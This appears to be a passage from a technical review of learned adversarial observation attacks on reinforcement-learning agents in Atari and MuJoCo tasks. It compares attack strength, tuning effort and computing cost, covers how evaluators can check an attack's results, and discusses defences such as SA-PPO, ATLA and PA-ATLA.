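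Sun and colleagues attribute PA-AD's large lead on Ant to the size of the observation, which makes SA-RL's search much harder. This is plausible, but size can't be the only factor, because the ranking of the two attacks differs between Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which have the same numbers of readings and torques.

### Atari games

For the Atari experiments, Sun and colleagues trained their own victims, using 6 million frames for each DQN agent and 10 million for each A2C agent. They trained the SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries with ACKTR, for 5 million frames against DQN and 10 million against A2C. The table shows four of the 13 combinations of game and victim, and each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes. The column for one-step attacks gives the lowest reward that any of those attacks produced.

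| Game and victim | Budget | Natural reward | Random noise | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 (MinBest with momentum) | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 (MinBest with momentum) | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 (MinQ) | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 46 (MaxDiff) | 1,752 | 4 |

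A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so −21 is the worst possible score. The standard deviation was zero, so the victim lost every game without scoring. Without an attack, it had won every game 21–0. In RoadRunner, PA-AD kept the victim at zero in all 1,000 episodes. It did the same to a DQN agent in Tutankham, with a budget of 0.00075. No adversary could have lowered the score further in these three cases, so PA-AD's result equals the true worst case.

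In Boxing, the score is the difference between the two fighters' points and can fall to −100. The victim's score of 19 under PA-AD means it still won on average, and a stronger attack may exist.

SA-RL's results are close to those of random noise in every row. In some other games the victim scored slightly higher under SA-RL than without an attack. For example, the A2C agent in RoadRunner scored 36,550 instead of 34,367. The SA-RL adversary apparently learned very little in these games. The comparison gave both attacks the same number of training frames, so it does not rule out that SA-RL would succeed with far more.

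A larger budget didn't help SA-RL much. Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended A2C agent in BankHeist with budgets of one and three grey levels (1/255 and 3/255) and averaged its reward over 50 episodes. Without an attack, the agent earned 1228. At the smaller budget, it earned 1132 under SA-RL and 436 under PA-AD. At the larger budget, it earned 928 under SA-RL, 697 under MinBest and 284 under PA-AD.

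PA-AD had the lowest average reward in all 13 combinations, but sometimes by only a small margin. Against the DQN agent in Seaquest, PA-AD reduced the average to 2,304 and MinBest with momentum reduced it to 2,337, a difference smaller than its standard error. Against the A2C agent in Pong, the averages were −13 with PA-AD and −11 with MinBest with momentum. An evaluator who ran only MinBest with momentum would have come close to PA-AD's result in these two cases. For the DQN agent in RoadRunner, however, the evaluator would have reported a reward of 15,823, while PA-AD could reduce it to zero.

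PA-AD probably leads because its director chooses which wrong action to aim for in each frame. A better search for the perturbation does not explain the lead, since PA-AD's actor took a single FGSM step per frame, while MinQ, MaxDiff and MinBest with momentum each used ten iterations. Sun and colleagues also varied the budget on three games for each type of victim, and PA-AD remained the strongest attack throughout.

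The results also vary from one training run to another. When Sun and colleagues tested different values of the actor's weight $\lambda$, the runs with the default value of 1 reduced the victim's score to −19 in Pong and 15 in Boxing, while the main experiments gave −21 and 19. A difference of a few points between two attacks on these games may therefore mean little. (Newer attacks on images cause similar damage by other means: in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, an undefended RoadRunner agent falls from 13,500 to between 0 and 160.)

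### A Pong agent compared with an image classifier

Sun and colleagues tested whether game-playing agents are more fragile than ordinary image classifiers by comparing a DQN agent for Pong with a classifier of similar architecture. They had trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they picked a random target other than the network's own choice and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network choose that target. With a budget of 0.005, the attack succeeded in 100 per cent of cases against the DQN and 15 per cent against the classifier.

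Their main explanation concerns the training objective. A classifier's loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises above the others, so training widens the gap between them. A DQN learns to predict returns accurately, and nothing in its loss rewards a wide gap between the best action and the second best. Let $g$ be the gap between the two highest outputs, and suppose that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change this gap by at most $k\epsilon$. The attacker then needs

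$$\epsilon \ge \frac{g}{k}$$

to change the network's choice. For the same $k$, a gap one tenth as wide means that a tenth of the budget may be enough.

An accurate DQN will often have narrow gaps between action values. If the agent can wait one step and still return the ball, waiting only delays the reward by one step, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth 99 per cent as much as moving at once. The explanation also requires $k$ to be similar for the two networks, which Sun and colleagues assume but do not measure.

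They also suggest that small networks are easier to attack. The usual DQN has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, while image classifiers may have a hundred. This might explain why agents are generally more fragile than state-of-the-art classifiers, but it can't explain the difference between 100 and 15 per cent, because the two networks in the experiment had similar architectures.

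Input size may also have contributed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a standard Atari observation has 28,224. Unless Sun and colleagues enlarged the photographs, the attacker could change about nine times as many inputs in Pong, and many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Several of Pong's joystick moves also do the same thing, so a good DQN should give them almost equal values. The test counts a switch between two such moves as a success, although it does not harm the agent. The experiment therefore shows that the agent's choice of action is easy to change, but measuring the resulting damage requires complete games like those in the table.

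### Speed of learning and computing time

PA-AD does considerable damage before its director has learned anything. In learning curves for Ant, averaged over ten random seeds, the victim's reward is much lower at the start of PA-AD's training than at the start of SA-RL's. Sun and colleagues explain that the actor always pushes the victim's behaviour as far as it can, so PA-AD starts out like MaxDiff, while SA-RL starts out like random noise. The victim's final reward on Ant was 1759 under MaxDiff and 5261 under random noise, which gives a rough idea of the size of PA-AD's early advantage.

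This explanation refers to victims with random actions, for which the actor maximises the shift. On Ant, the actor instead aims for a target torque, and an exact solver would stop once it reached the target. The head start probably comes from the FGSM step, which moves nearly every reading by the full budget even when the target is close.

In CartPole, PA-AD also learned faster than SA-RL, although both attacks eventually lowered the agent's reward to the same level. Sun and colleagues cite this as evidence that PA-AD works well even when an agent has fewer readings than actions. But CartPole has four readings and two actions, so it does not test that case.

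MountainCar helps separate the effect of sparse rewards from that of observation size. SA-RL outputs only two numbers per step there, and PA-AD's director chooses one of three moves, so both search problems are small. Even so, PA-AD reduced the victim's reward almost to the minimum, while SA-RL left it much higher. A DQN victim keeps its action under most small perturbations, so many of SA-RL's trials have no effect that it can learn from. Each of PA-AD's trials targets a specific action, so it is more likely to have a visible effect.

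End-to-end attacks can still work on MountainCar. Russo and Proutiere's learned adversary, trained with DDPG, did considerable damage to a different MountainCar victim without using the victim's gradients. The training algorithm and how it explores may matter as much as the attack's formulation.

The published computing times disagree. Sun and colleagues measured the following training times, in hours, on GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards:

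| Task | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1.92 | 1.46 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Ant | 4.88 | 3.76 |

PA-AD was 20 to 24 per cent faster than SA-RL, with a saving of 23 per cent on Ant and 24 per cent on Walker2d. Sun and colleagues attribute the saving to PA-AD's smaller network. If that were the main cause, the relative saving should be clearly larger on Ant, where the two networks differ most in size, than on Walker2d.

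In more recent measurements, SA-RL took less computing time per adversary. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran both attacks on CPUs with many training settings. For each victim, 1,296 PA-AD adversaries took about 935 CPU-hours and 600 SA-RL adversaries took about 275. PA-AD therefore took 0.72 CPU-hours per adversary, over 50% more than SA-RL's 0.46.

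Another paper by the same researchers, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), shows where the extra time goes. On HalfCheetah, training an agent and an adversary in alternation took 4.57 hours with PA-AD and 2.53 hours with SA-RL. Updating the networks took 1.73 hours in both cases, so PA-AD's smaller output saved no measurable time. The whole difference came from data collection, which took 2.83 hours with PA-AD and 0.77 with SA-RL. To find each perturbation, PA-AD has to compute a gradient through the victim's network, while SA-RL only has to run its own network once.

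These results fit the small size of the networks. With hidden layers of 64 units, going from 17 outputs to six removes about 700 of SA-RL's 6,400 weights and biases. This saves little computation compared with what an extra gradient at every step adds. Sun and colleagues expected PA-AD to be slightly slower when an agent has about as many readings as actions. Their measurements and the later ones used different hardware and code, so neither set gives a general ratio. For robots with short observations, an evaluator should time both attacks on the machine they will use.

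### Choosing an attack

The choice between the two attacks depends first on access to the victim's network, because PA-AD needs the victim's gradients. A tester who can run a robot's controller in a simulator but can't inspect its network can still use SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with Snooping, another attack that needs no access to the network. Snooping trains an imitation of the victim on 100 recorded episodes and computes MaxDiff perturbations on the imitation. It reduced the reward to 2234 on Hopper and 3668 on Ant, while SA-RL reduced it to 636 and −872. However, SA-RL's advantage depends on millions of trial steps, so Snooping is more practical for a tester with only a limited number of recordings.

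A tester who cannot access the agent's network has no good option among these attacks if the agent observes images. Sun and colleagues suggest training a stand-in agent on the same task, running PA-AD against it, and applying the resulting perturbations to the real victim's observations. They leave this to future work, and PA-AD's optimality guarantee would not hold for the real victim.

If the network is available, the choice next depends on the size of the observation compared with the number of actions. For image observations the evidence clearly favours PA-AD, since SA-RL did little more damage than random noise in the Atari games. An evaluator who reported only SA-RL's results there would make a very fragile agent look robust. For a machine with three sensors and fifty motors, however, SA-RL would have to choose only three numbers, while the director would have to choose fifty. Sun and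 colleagues recommend SA-RL for such tasks, although none of their experiments included one, and for tasks with few possible states. When there are few states, the evaluator may not need a neural network, because applying the Bellman operator repeatedly gives the worst case exactly if the transition probabilities are known.

PA-AD is worth trying when rewards are sparse, even if the observation has few dimensions, as in MountainCar. SA-RL is also more sensitive than PA-AD to its training settings, so a single SA-RL run that does little damage is weak evidence that the victim is robust.

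For robots like HalfCheetah and Ant, the published results don't justify relying on either attack alone. It makes sense for an evaluator with the network and the simulator to run both and keep the lower reward, since each result is an upper limit on the worst-case reward. On the HalfCheetah victim, using only PA-AD would have overestimated the worst-case reward by at least 304 points, and on the Ant victim, using only SA-RL would have overestimated it by at least 1,708. At the 2026 rates, training one adversary of each kind takes a little over one CPU-hour in total. The search over training settings took much longer, at more than 1,200 CPU-hours per victim for the two attacks together.

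## Checking that a learned attack was strong enough

A successful attack demonstrates a real weakness. If the walker falls while the adversary stays within its budget, it doesn't matter how the evaluator found that adversary. A failed attack is much less conclusive, because the attacked reward is high both when the victim is robust and when the adversary's training went badly.

As with the one-step attacks, the victim's expected total reward $J(\nu)$ under any permitted adversary $\nu$ is an upper limit on its worst-case reward $J^*$. In practice the evaluator has only an estimate of $J(\nu)$, from $n$ episodes with average reward $\bar{J}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With about 95 per cent confidence,

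$$J^* \le \bar{J} + 1.64\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In Sun and colleagues' 2021 results, the undefended walker averaged 1086 over 50 episodes under SA-RL, with a standard deviation of 516, so the limit is about 1206. Under PA-AD it averaged 804, with a standard deviation of 130, so the limit is about 834. Running more episodes brings the limit closer to $J(\nu)$, but getting it closer to $J^*$ requires a stronger adversary.

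### How much searching a learned attack needs

The strength of a learned adversary depends heavily on the settings used to train it. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rates of the adversary's policy and value networks from 0.3 to 3 times those used to train the victim. They also tried keeping the rates constant or lowering them gradually, and set the entropy coefficient, which rewards the adversary for varying its perturbations, to 0 or 0.003. They trained 100 to 200 adversaries per victim and reported the victim's lowest reward under any of them. For PA-AD, Sun and colleagues kept the strongest of 50 adversaries.

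Another of their experiments shows how misleading a single run can be. They trained both attacks against the walker with 216 combinations of learning rates, entropy coefficient and PPO clipping threshold. Only one SA-RL setting reduced the reward to between 1000 and 2000, and most left it between 4000 and 4500. With PA-AD, about 10 per cent of the settings reduced the reward to between 500 and 1000, and another 10 per cent to between 1000 and 2000.

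Most of the SA-RL adversaries barely reduced the walker's reward from its natural value of 4472. They were weaker than random noise, which needs no training and reduced the reward to 3007.

An evaluator can use these figures to estimate roughly how many settings to try. Twenty settings picked at random from the 216 would have a 9 per cent chance of including the one good SA-RL setting. The chance rises to 46 per cent with 100 settings and 93 per cent with 200. For PA-AD, 20 random settings would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that pushes the reward below 1000. The estimate is based on one victim and ignores random variation between runs with the same setting, but it suggests that a search with 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries is not excessive.

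Andam and colleagues found in 2026 that the attack settings that produced the strongest adversaries against agents from one training method were often ineffective against agents from another. Reusing settings saves a great deal of computing time, but it can distort comparisons between defences. If researchers tune an attack on an older defence and reuse the settings on their own, the new defence may look more robust only because the settings don't suit it.

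They responded by training 2,328 attackers per agent, adding 432 with Robust Sarsa to their large SA-RL and PA-AD searches. They report that earlier work usually trained 30 to 200. In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues varied the learning rates, the entropy coefficient, the clipping range and the initial spread of the adversary's outputs, using 2 million training steps and three random seeds.

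### Whether the two attacks had equal tuning

On the undefended MuJoCo agents, SA-RL's published figures come from 100 to 200 adversaries per victim and PA-AD's from 50, so more attempts do not explain PA-AD's lead on three of the four tasks. The test with 216 settings is the fairest comparison because both attacks used the same grid, but it covers only the walker.

SA-RL's results on the agents that Sun and colleagues retrained are less reliable. According to their appendix, they trained the SA-RL adversaries with the settings that had worked best for an ordinary PPO agent. These settings may not produce a strong adversary, and the test on the walker suggests that most settings don't. SA-RL might therefore have done more damage to these agents after a full search over settings.

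In the Atari experiments, both attacks used the same training algorithm, learning rate and number of frames, and the paper describes no search over settings. This probably favours PA-AD, which is less sensitive to its settings. SA-RL's Atari results may therefore understate what a well-tuned version could do, although the size of an image is still a good reason to expect it to struggle on these games.

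### Cases in which a supposedly weaker attack did more damage

Robust Sarsa sometimes reduced reward more than SA-RL did, even though SA-RL plans ahead and Robust Sarsa does not. In the full results of Zhang and colleagues, this happened for five of the 28 victims, which came from seven training methods on four tasks. For example, Robust Sarsa reduced the reward of a walker with an LSTM to 1259, while SA-RL reduced it to 1523. For a HalfCheetah agent retrained against SA-RL, the rewards were 2170 under Robust Sarsa and 2709 under SA-RL.

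Four of these five differences are less than two standard errors, so they don't establish that Robust Sarsa was stronger. Still, in these five cases SA-RL did not clearly improve on an attack that it should beat in theory. Four of the five victims contain an LSTM, compared with 12 of all 28 victims, which may mean that adversaries are harder to train against agents with memory.

PA-AD is not always the strongest attack either. It did the most damage to 11 of the 12 robustly trained MuJoCo agents that Sun and colleagues tested. The exception was the Hopper agent trained with PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD adversary. SA-RL reduced this agent's reward to 1529, and PA-AD only to 2521. The agent had probably learned to resist PA-AD's perturbations specifically. An evaluator can easily overestimate a retrained agent's robustness by testing it only with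 the attack it trained against.

Later results are more mixed. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports six attacks on 20 MuJoCo agents. PA-AD did the most damage to ten of them, SA-RL to seven and Robust Sarsa to three. The table shows four of the agents. RADIAL and WocaR are defences that change the training objective. RADIAL limits the training loss under the worst perturbation, and WocaR estimates the worst-case value of each action.

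| Victim | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undefended | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 1171 | 1452 | 2124 |
| Walker2d, RADIAL | 1239 | 426 | 1353 |
| Ant, undefended | 1097 | −1398 | −3107 |

On the undefended Hopper agent, SA-RL did far more damage than PA-AD. In the 2021 tests, which used the same budget on a different Hopper agent, PA-AD was stronger, reducing the agent's reward to 160, compared with 636 under SA-RL. The task alone therefore doesn't determine which attack will be stronger.

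Leaving out an attack can also change which defence looks best. Under PA-AD alone, the RADIAL agent was the most robust of the five Ant agents, with a reward of 3261. But SA-RL reduced its reward to 2364, while no attack reduced the reward of the agent from Li and colleagues' defence below 2825.

The algorithm that trains the adversary also affects how strong the attack is. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports tests on a robust Ant agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC). SA-RL reduced the agent's reward to 1738 when PPO trained the adversary, but only to 4710 when SAC did. A PGD attack that used a critic reduced it to 1487, lower than any learned attack did.

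### A checking procedure

An evaluator can first run random noise and the one-step attacks that suit the victim, including Robust Sarsa if the actions are continuous, and record the victim's lowest reward under any of them. The optimal adversary does at least as much damage as any of these attacks, so a learned adversary that leaves the victim with a reward higher than this minimum is not close to optimal.

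The evaluator should next run SA-RL and, if the victim's network is available, PA-AD, varying at least the learning rates and the entropy coefficient for both and repeating the search for every new victim. It helps to record how the lowest reward changes as the number of adversaries grows. The search should continue if that reward is still falling after 100 adversaries. With SA-RL, even a reward that has stopped falling is only moderately reassuring, because a single good setting among 216 can easily be found late.

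If the victim's reward is still falling when the adversary's training ends, the adversary needs more steps. A flat learning curve is harder to interpret, because training may have converged to a strong attack or never made any progress. Agreement between two different methods, such as SA-RL and PA-AD on CartPole, is better evidence of a strong attack than one flat curve.

Every perturbation permitted at a small budget is also permitted at a larger one, so the worst-case reward cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured reward rises by more than sampling error, the adversary for the larger budget is too weak, and the evaluator can use the smaller-budget adversary instead. A budget large enough to replace the whole observation should sharply reduce the reward of almost any agent that relies on its observations. If the reward stays high, the attack is probably too weak.

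Testing several budgets also shows how large a perturbation an agent can withstand. A RADIAL-trained DQN agent playing RoadRunner earned a reward of 39,102 without an attack. Sun and colleagues found that PA-AD reduced this to 38,214 with a budget of one grey level and to 1,366 with a budget of three.

PA-AD's actor and most one-step attacks need informative gradients from the victim's network, and without them an attack can miss a weakness. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct label. Under PGD, a six-layer network trained this way labelled 56 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 5 per cent for the same network with ordinary training. The gradients of the network trained by reinforcement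 learning were small and changed direction erratically, so PGD made little progress.

The classifiers trained by reinforcement learning were still vulnerable to perturbations computed on ordinarily trained classifiers, and most of their advantage disappeared under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The experiments tested classifiers, not agents acting over many steps, so they don't show that game-playing agents have the same problem. But they are a good reason to distrust a high reward measured only under gradient attacks as evidence of robustness.

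Some results on the RADIAL agent in RoadRunner look like a similar failure. With a budget of three grey levels, random noise reduced its reward to 23,766, while MinQ left it at 39,866 and MinBest with momentum at 35,598. Both gradient attacks used 30 steps of PGD. Either their searches failed or their objectives did not suit this victim. The evaluator can then try more steps, several random starting points, or perturbations computed on another agent. If PA-AD used a single FGSM step, replacing it with PGD is an obvious improvement. SA-RL is a useful check because it doesn't use the victim's gradients.

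**Memory.** If the victim has an LSTM, the adversary should have one too, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. An evaluator with access to the network could also give the adversary the victim's memory as input. The true state and the memory together determine how the victim will respond to a perturbed observation, so the adversary's problem would again be an ordinary MDP.

Picking the adversary with the lowest average reward favours adversaries that were lucky. Suppose 200 adversaries are equally strong and each would reduce the walker's reward to 1086 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 516 across episodes. Over 50 episodes, each average has a standard error of about 73, so the lowest of the 200 averages would typically be around 886, about 200 points too low. Real adversaries differ in strength, so the error is usually smaller, but the evaluator can avoid it by running the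 chosen adversary again on new episodes and reporting only those results. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* uses separate random seeds for its evaluation, with 20 episodes per result.

### Reporting the result

The main result should be the lowest reward under any attack, reported with its standard deviation, the number of episodes and the number of adversaries of each kind. An average over several attacks can hide a serious weakness. In the 2021 tests by Sun and colleagues, an Ant agent retrained against SA-RL had an average reward of 3745 across five attacks, but a reward of only 220 under PA-AD. Adding more weak attacks to the test would raise the average without making the agent safer.

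Results also vary between agents trained in the same way with different random seeds. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 21 agents with each method and reported results for the one with median robustness. They attacked all 21 with random noise, a critic-based attack, MaxDiff and Robust Sarsa, and ranked them by the lowest reward each received under any of these attacks. They then ran SA-RL only on the median agent. Li and colleagues followed a similar procedure with 17 agents and ran SA-RL and PA-AD only on the chosen one because these attacks take a lot of computation.

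Reporting the median agent prevents researchers from presenting their luckiest training run. But attacks that take little compute don't always rank agents in the same order as learned attacks, so they can pick the wrong agent as the median. In the 2021 results, a defended walker trained with SA-PPO had a lowest reward of 3668 under the four low-compute attacks, and one retrained against SA-RL had 3239. Both learned attacks reversed that order. The rewards were 2908 and 3663 under SA-RL, and 1042 and 1224 under PA-AD. These two agents came from different training methods, but the same reversal could happen among 21 agents from one method, and the reported agent would then not be the median under the strongest attacks.

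Running a search as large as Andam and colleagues' on each of the 21 agents would take about 25,000 CPU-hours for SA-RL and PA-AD. Training twenty PA-AD adversaries per agent would take about 300 CPU-hours in total, at the rate they measured in 2026. An evaluator could rank the agents with this smaller search and run the full search only on the median agent. The spread across all 21 agents is also worth reporting. The median describes a training method, so anyone who plans to use a particular agent still has to attack that agent.

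Software can make such tests easier to repeat, but libraries differ in the attacks they include. *RoAd-RL* was developed to make robustness claims easier to compare, because researchers use different attack settings, budgets and measures. It automates tests over several budgets and seeds, and can report the worst episodes as well as the average. Its three gradient attacks are FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential readings. None of them learns to plan ahead, so a high reward in this benchmark is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in the worst case. The advrl library, which Andam and colleagues released in 2026, includes learned attacks and tools for large searches over their settings.

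## Training agents against learned adversaries and testing them again

A developer who finds that an agent fails under attack can retrain it with false readings included. Early attempts used gradient attacks and sometimes made the agent more fragile. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained against the critic-based attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. On Hopper, such an agent's lowest reward across six attacks was 291, compared with 636 for an agent without any defence. On the walker, the figures were 733 and 1086. SA-RL and PA-AD provide stronger adversaries, and agents trained against them often do much better, but in some tasks no policy is fully robust.

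### What a robust agent can achieve

In an ordinary MDP, at least one deterministic policy is best from every state, so an agent gains nothing by choosing its actions at random. According to Theorem 3 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, this is not always true when an adversary alters the observations, because some SA-MDPs have a memoryless randomised policy that no memoryless deterministic policy can match from every state. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation.

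The proof uses the three-state task in which choosing actions by coin toss was worth 50 from every state. The adversary can present any state as any other, so if a deterministic policy's action depends on the observation, the adversary can choose the action in every state and the policy is worth 0. The other two deterministic policies ignore the observation. One always stays, which earns nothing from the first state. The other always moves on and earns a reward only when it leaves the first state. If the third state leads back to the first, that happens every third step, and the policy is worth at most 34 from any state.

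Theorem 4 states that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state, even among randomised policies. In the same task, always staying has a value of 100 from the third state, so a best policy must match that. It must therefore never move on, whatever it observes, because the adversary could present any observation in the third state. But an agent that never moves on gets no reward from the first state, where tossing a coin has a value of 50. No policy is best from both states, so the developer has to decide which starting states matter more.

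The 2020 paper left open whether an agent with memory could avoid this conflict. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that it cannot. Suppose an agent with memory were best from every state. If it starts in the first state and receives correct readings, it must move on at some point, say after $n$ readings of "first state". An adversary can send the same $n$ readings while the agent is in the third state. The agent then has the same history, so it may move on there too and lose reward, which means it cannot guarantee 100 from the third state.

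The conflict disappears once the developer fixes the probability of each starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest worst-case value then exists for tasks with finitely many states and actions, provided that the policy may use memory. Such a policy forms a Nash equilibrium with some adversary strategy, meaning that neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing its strategy alone.

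### Why memory can help

SA-RL treats the victim as fixed and trains the adversary. If the adversary is fixed and the agent learns, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, as Zhang and colleagues show in Lemma 2 of the 2021 paper. In a POMDP, the agent never sees the state $s$ itself, only an observation $o$ that it receives with probability $O(o|s)$. Here the adversary supplies these probabilities:

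$$O(o|s) = \nu(o|s)$$

The best policy in a POMDP usually depends on past observations and actions, because they carry information about the current state.

The three-state task can illustrate this. Suppose the third state leads back to the first, the agent starts in the first, and a fixed adversary reports "second state" at every step. A memoryless agent always receives the same observation, so it can only choose a single probability of moving on. The best probability is about 0.1, which gives a value of about 61. An agent that remembers its actions can move on once and then stay, which gives a value of $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$.

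If the adversary can also adapt, memory may help it too. Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a two-decision game in which the agent's value is 0.25 when neither side has memory and 0 when both do. With memory, the adversary can choose its false report based on the agent's first action, which helps it more than memory helps the agent.

In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, memory helped the agent instead. The game's value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 when neither the agent nor the adversary had memory, and 0.817 when both did. The adversary could change the image by a Euclidean distance of 500, or about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to make the starting position uncertain because, from the usual start, the agent could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, so false images had no effect on it.

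Their algorithm splits each time step into two half-steps. The adversary picks the report in the first, and the agent picks its action in the second. The algorithm then searches the resulting game, keeping a lower and an upper bound on its value, and stops when the bounds are close enough. These bounds limit the worst case from both sides, which an attacked reward from SA-RL or PA-AD does not do.

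This precision is possible only for short games. The Freeway test covered 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. In random games with four actions, every two extra decisions multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30. A game with ten decisions had 3.1 million states and required about 37 minutes of computing time and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 decisions and continuous readings, so developers of HalfCheetah agents still depend on approximate training and on attacks to check the result.

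### Penalising changes in behaviour

SA-PPO, the 2020 defence, trains no adversary. It follows from Theorem 5, the theorem behind MaxDiff, which limits the victim's loss by how far a perturbation can shift its action distribution in total variation. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)}$$

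Keeping the KL divergence small therefore keeps the possible loss small. SA-PPO adds it to the usual PPO loss as a penalty with weight $\kappa$:

$$L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

The inner maximum is the MaxDiff objective. Each training update looks for the permitted observation that changes the agent's behaviour most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change. It can search for the maximum with gradients or compute an upper bound on it with convex relaxation.

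The bound is too loose to certify a trained agent, so the evidence for SA-PPO comes from attacks. For a single normally distributed torque with a fixed standard deviation, the bound is informative at $\gamma = 0.99$ only if the mean torque shifts by less than about 0.02 standard deviations.

A large penalty can also make the agent too insensitive to its readings. With $\kappa = 1$, the highest value that Zhang and colleagues tried on Hopper in 2021, the natural reward was 1436, compared with 3705 at the value they chose. On HalfCheetah, the chosen SA-PPO agent had a natural reward of 3632, about half that of the undefended agent, but the SA-RL attack lowered it only to 3028. On the walker, the penalty did not lower the natural reward, which was 4487 with it and 4472 without.

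SA-DQN applies the same idea to agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value. Let $a^*(s)$ be the preferred action in the true state. For each state, the added loss is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*(s))\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

The bracket is positive if some permitted observation makes another action look better than the preferred one. The loss stops falling once the preferred action leads by at least $c$ at every permitted observation. Unlike ordinary training, this trains a DQN to widen the gap between the values of its best and second-best actions.

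RADIAL computes its worst-case loss with interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every input through the network, layer by layer. The limits are exact for a single linear unit, but over many layers they can become much wider than the true range because the method ignores how the units depend on one another.

### ATLA: training the agent and SA-RL together

A smooth policy can still rely on readings that an adversary controls, as the agents in the gridworld and the three-state task do. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) exposes the agent to such an adversary during training. Zhang and colleagues start with untrained networks for both and alternate between two steps. First, the adversary stays fixed while the agent collects a batch of experience under attack and updates its policy with PPO. Then the agent stays fixed while the SA-RL adversary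 collects its own batch, with the reward negated, and updates its policy. In their experiments, each makes one update per turn.

The agent learns from the perturbed observations, since these are all it will have after training. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the true states to its policy and to the estimate used to evaluate its actions, but the agent performed worse.

While the adversary stays fixed, the agent's task is a POMDP, so the second version uses an LSTM agent trained on sequences of up to 100 steps. The third version adds SA-PPO's penalty to the LSTM agent. Convex relaxation would take a lot of computation for an LSTM, so this version searches for the worst observation with two noisy gradient steps.

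The table shows the median agent for each method. The lowest reward is the minimum across six attacks: random noise, a critic-based attack, MaxDiff, Snooping, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL.

| Training method | Ant, natural | Ant, lowest | Walker2d, natural | Walker2d, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5687 | −872 | 4472 | 1086 |
| PPO with LSTM | 5696 | −513 | 2785 | 1259 |
| SA-PPO | 4292 | 2511 | 4487 | 2908 |
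| ATLA | 4894 | 33 | 3138 | 2213 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 5612 | 716 | 3920 | 3219 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 5359 | 3765 | 3842 | 3239 |

On Ant, most of the improvement comes from the penalty. Without it, alternating training leaves the agent with almost no reward under the strongest attack, and adding an LSTM raises that reward by only about 700. Adding the penalty as well raises it to 3765, well above SA-PPO's 2511, so the learned adversary and the LSTM also contribute. On the walker, ATLA with an LSTM is as robust without the penalty as with it.

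An LSTM alone adds little robustness, since ordinary training gives the agent no experience of false readings. According to the paper's discussion, alternating training without an LSTM outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the paper's results SA-PPO has the higher worst-case reward on all four tasks. The two are close on Hopper, where SA-PPO scores 1076 and alternating training scores 976.

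ATLA takes more training than ordinary PPO. Zhang and colleagues used 5 million steps instead of 2 million on the three smaller tasks, and rewarded the agent for varying its actions more, because learning under attack requires more exploration. Robustness can also fall temporarily during training, so stopping early can leave a much more fragile agent. On the walker, the full ATLA agent's reward under the Robust Sarsa attack was 1744 after 40 per cent of training, 739 after 60 per cent and 3239 at the end.

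### PA-ATLA, and what an average can hide

PA-ATLA keeps the alternating loop but trains a PA-AD adversary instead of an SA-RL one. Sun and colleagues compared PA-ATLA with SA-PPO and the full version of ATLA, testing all three against PA-AD and the older attacks. The last column shows the average over random noise, MaxDiff, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Task and training method | Natural reward | Under SA-RL | Under PA-AD | Average under attack |
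|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4292 | 2511 | −1296 | 2855 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5359 | 3765 | 220 | 3745 |
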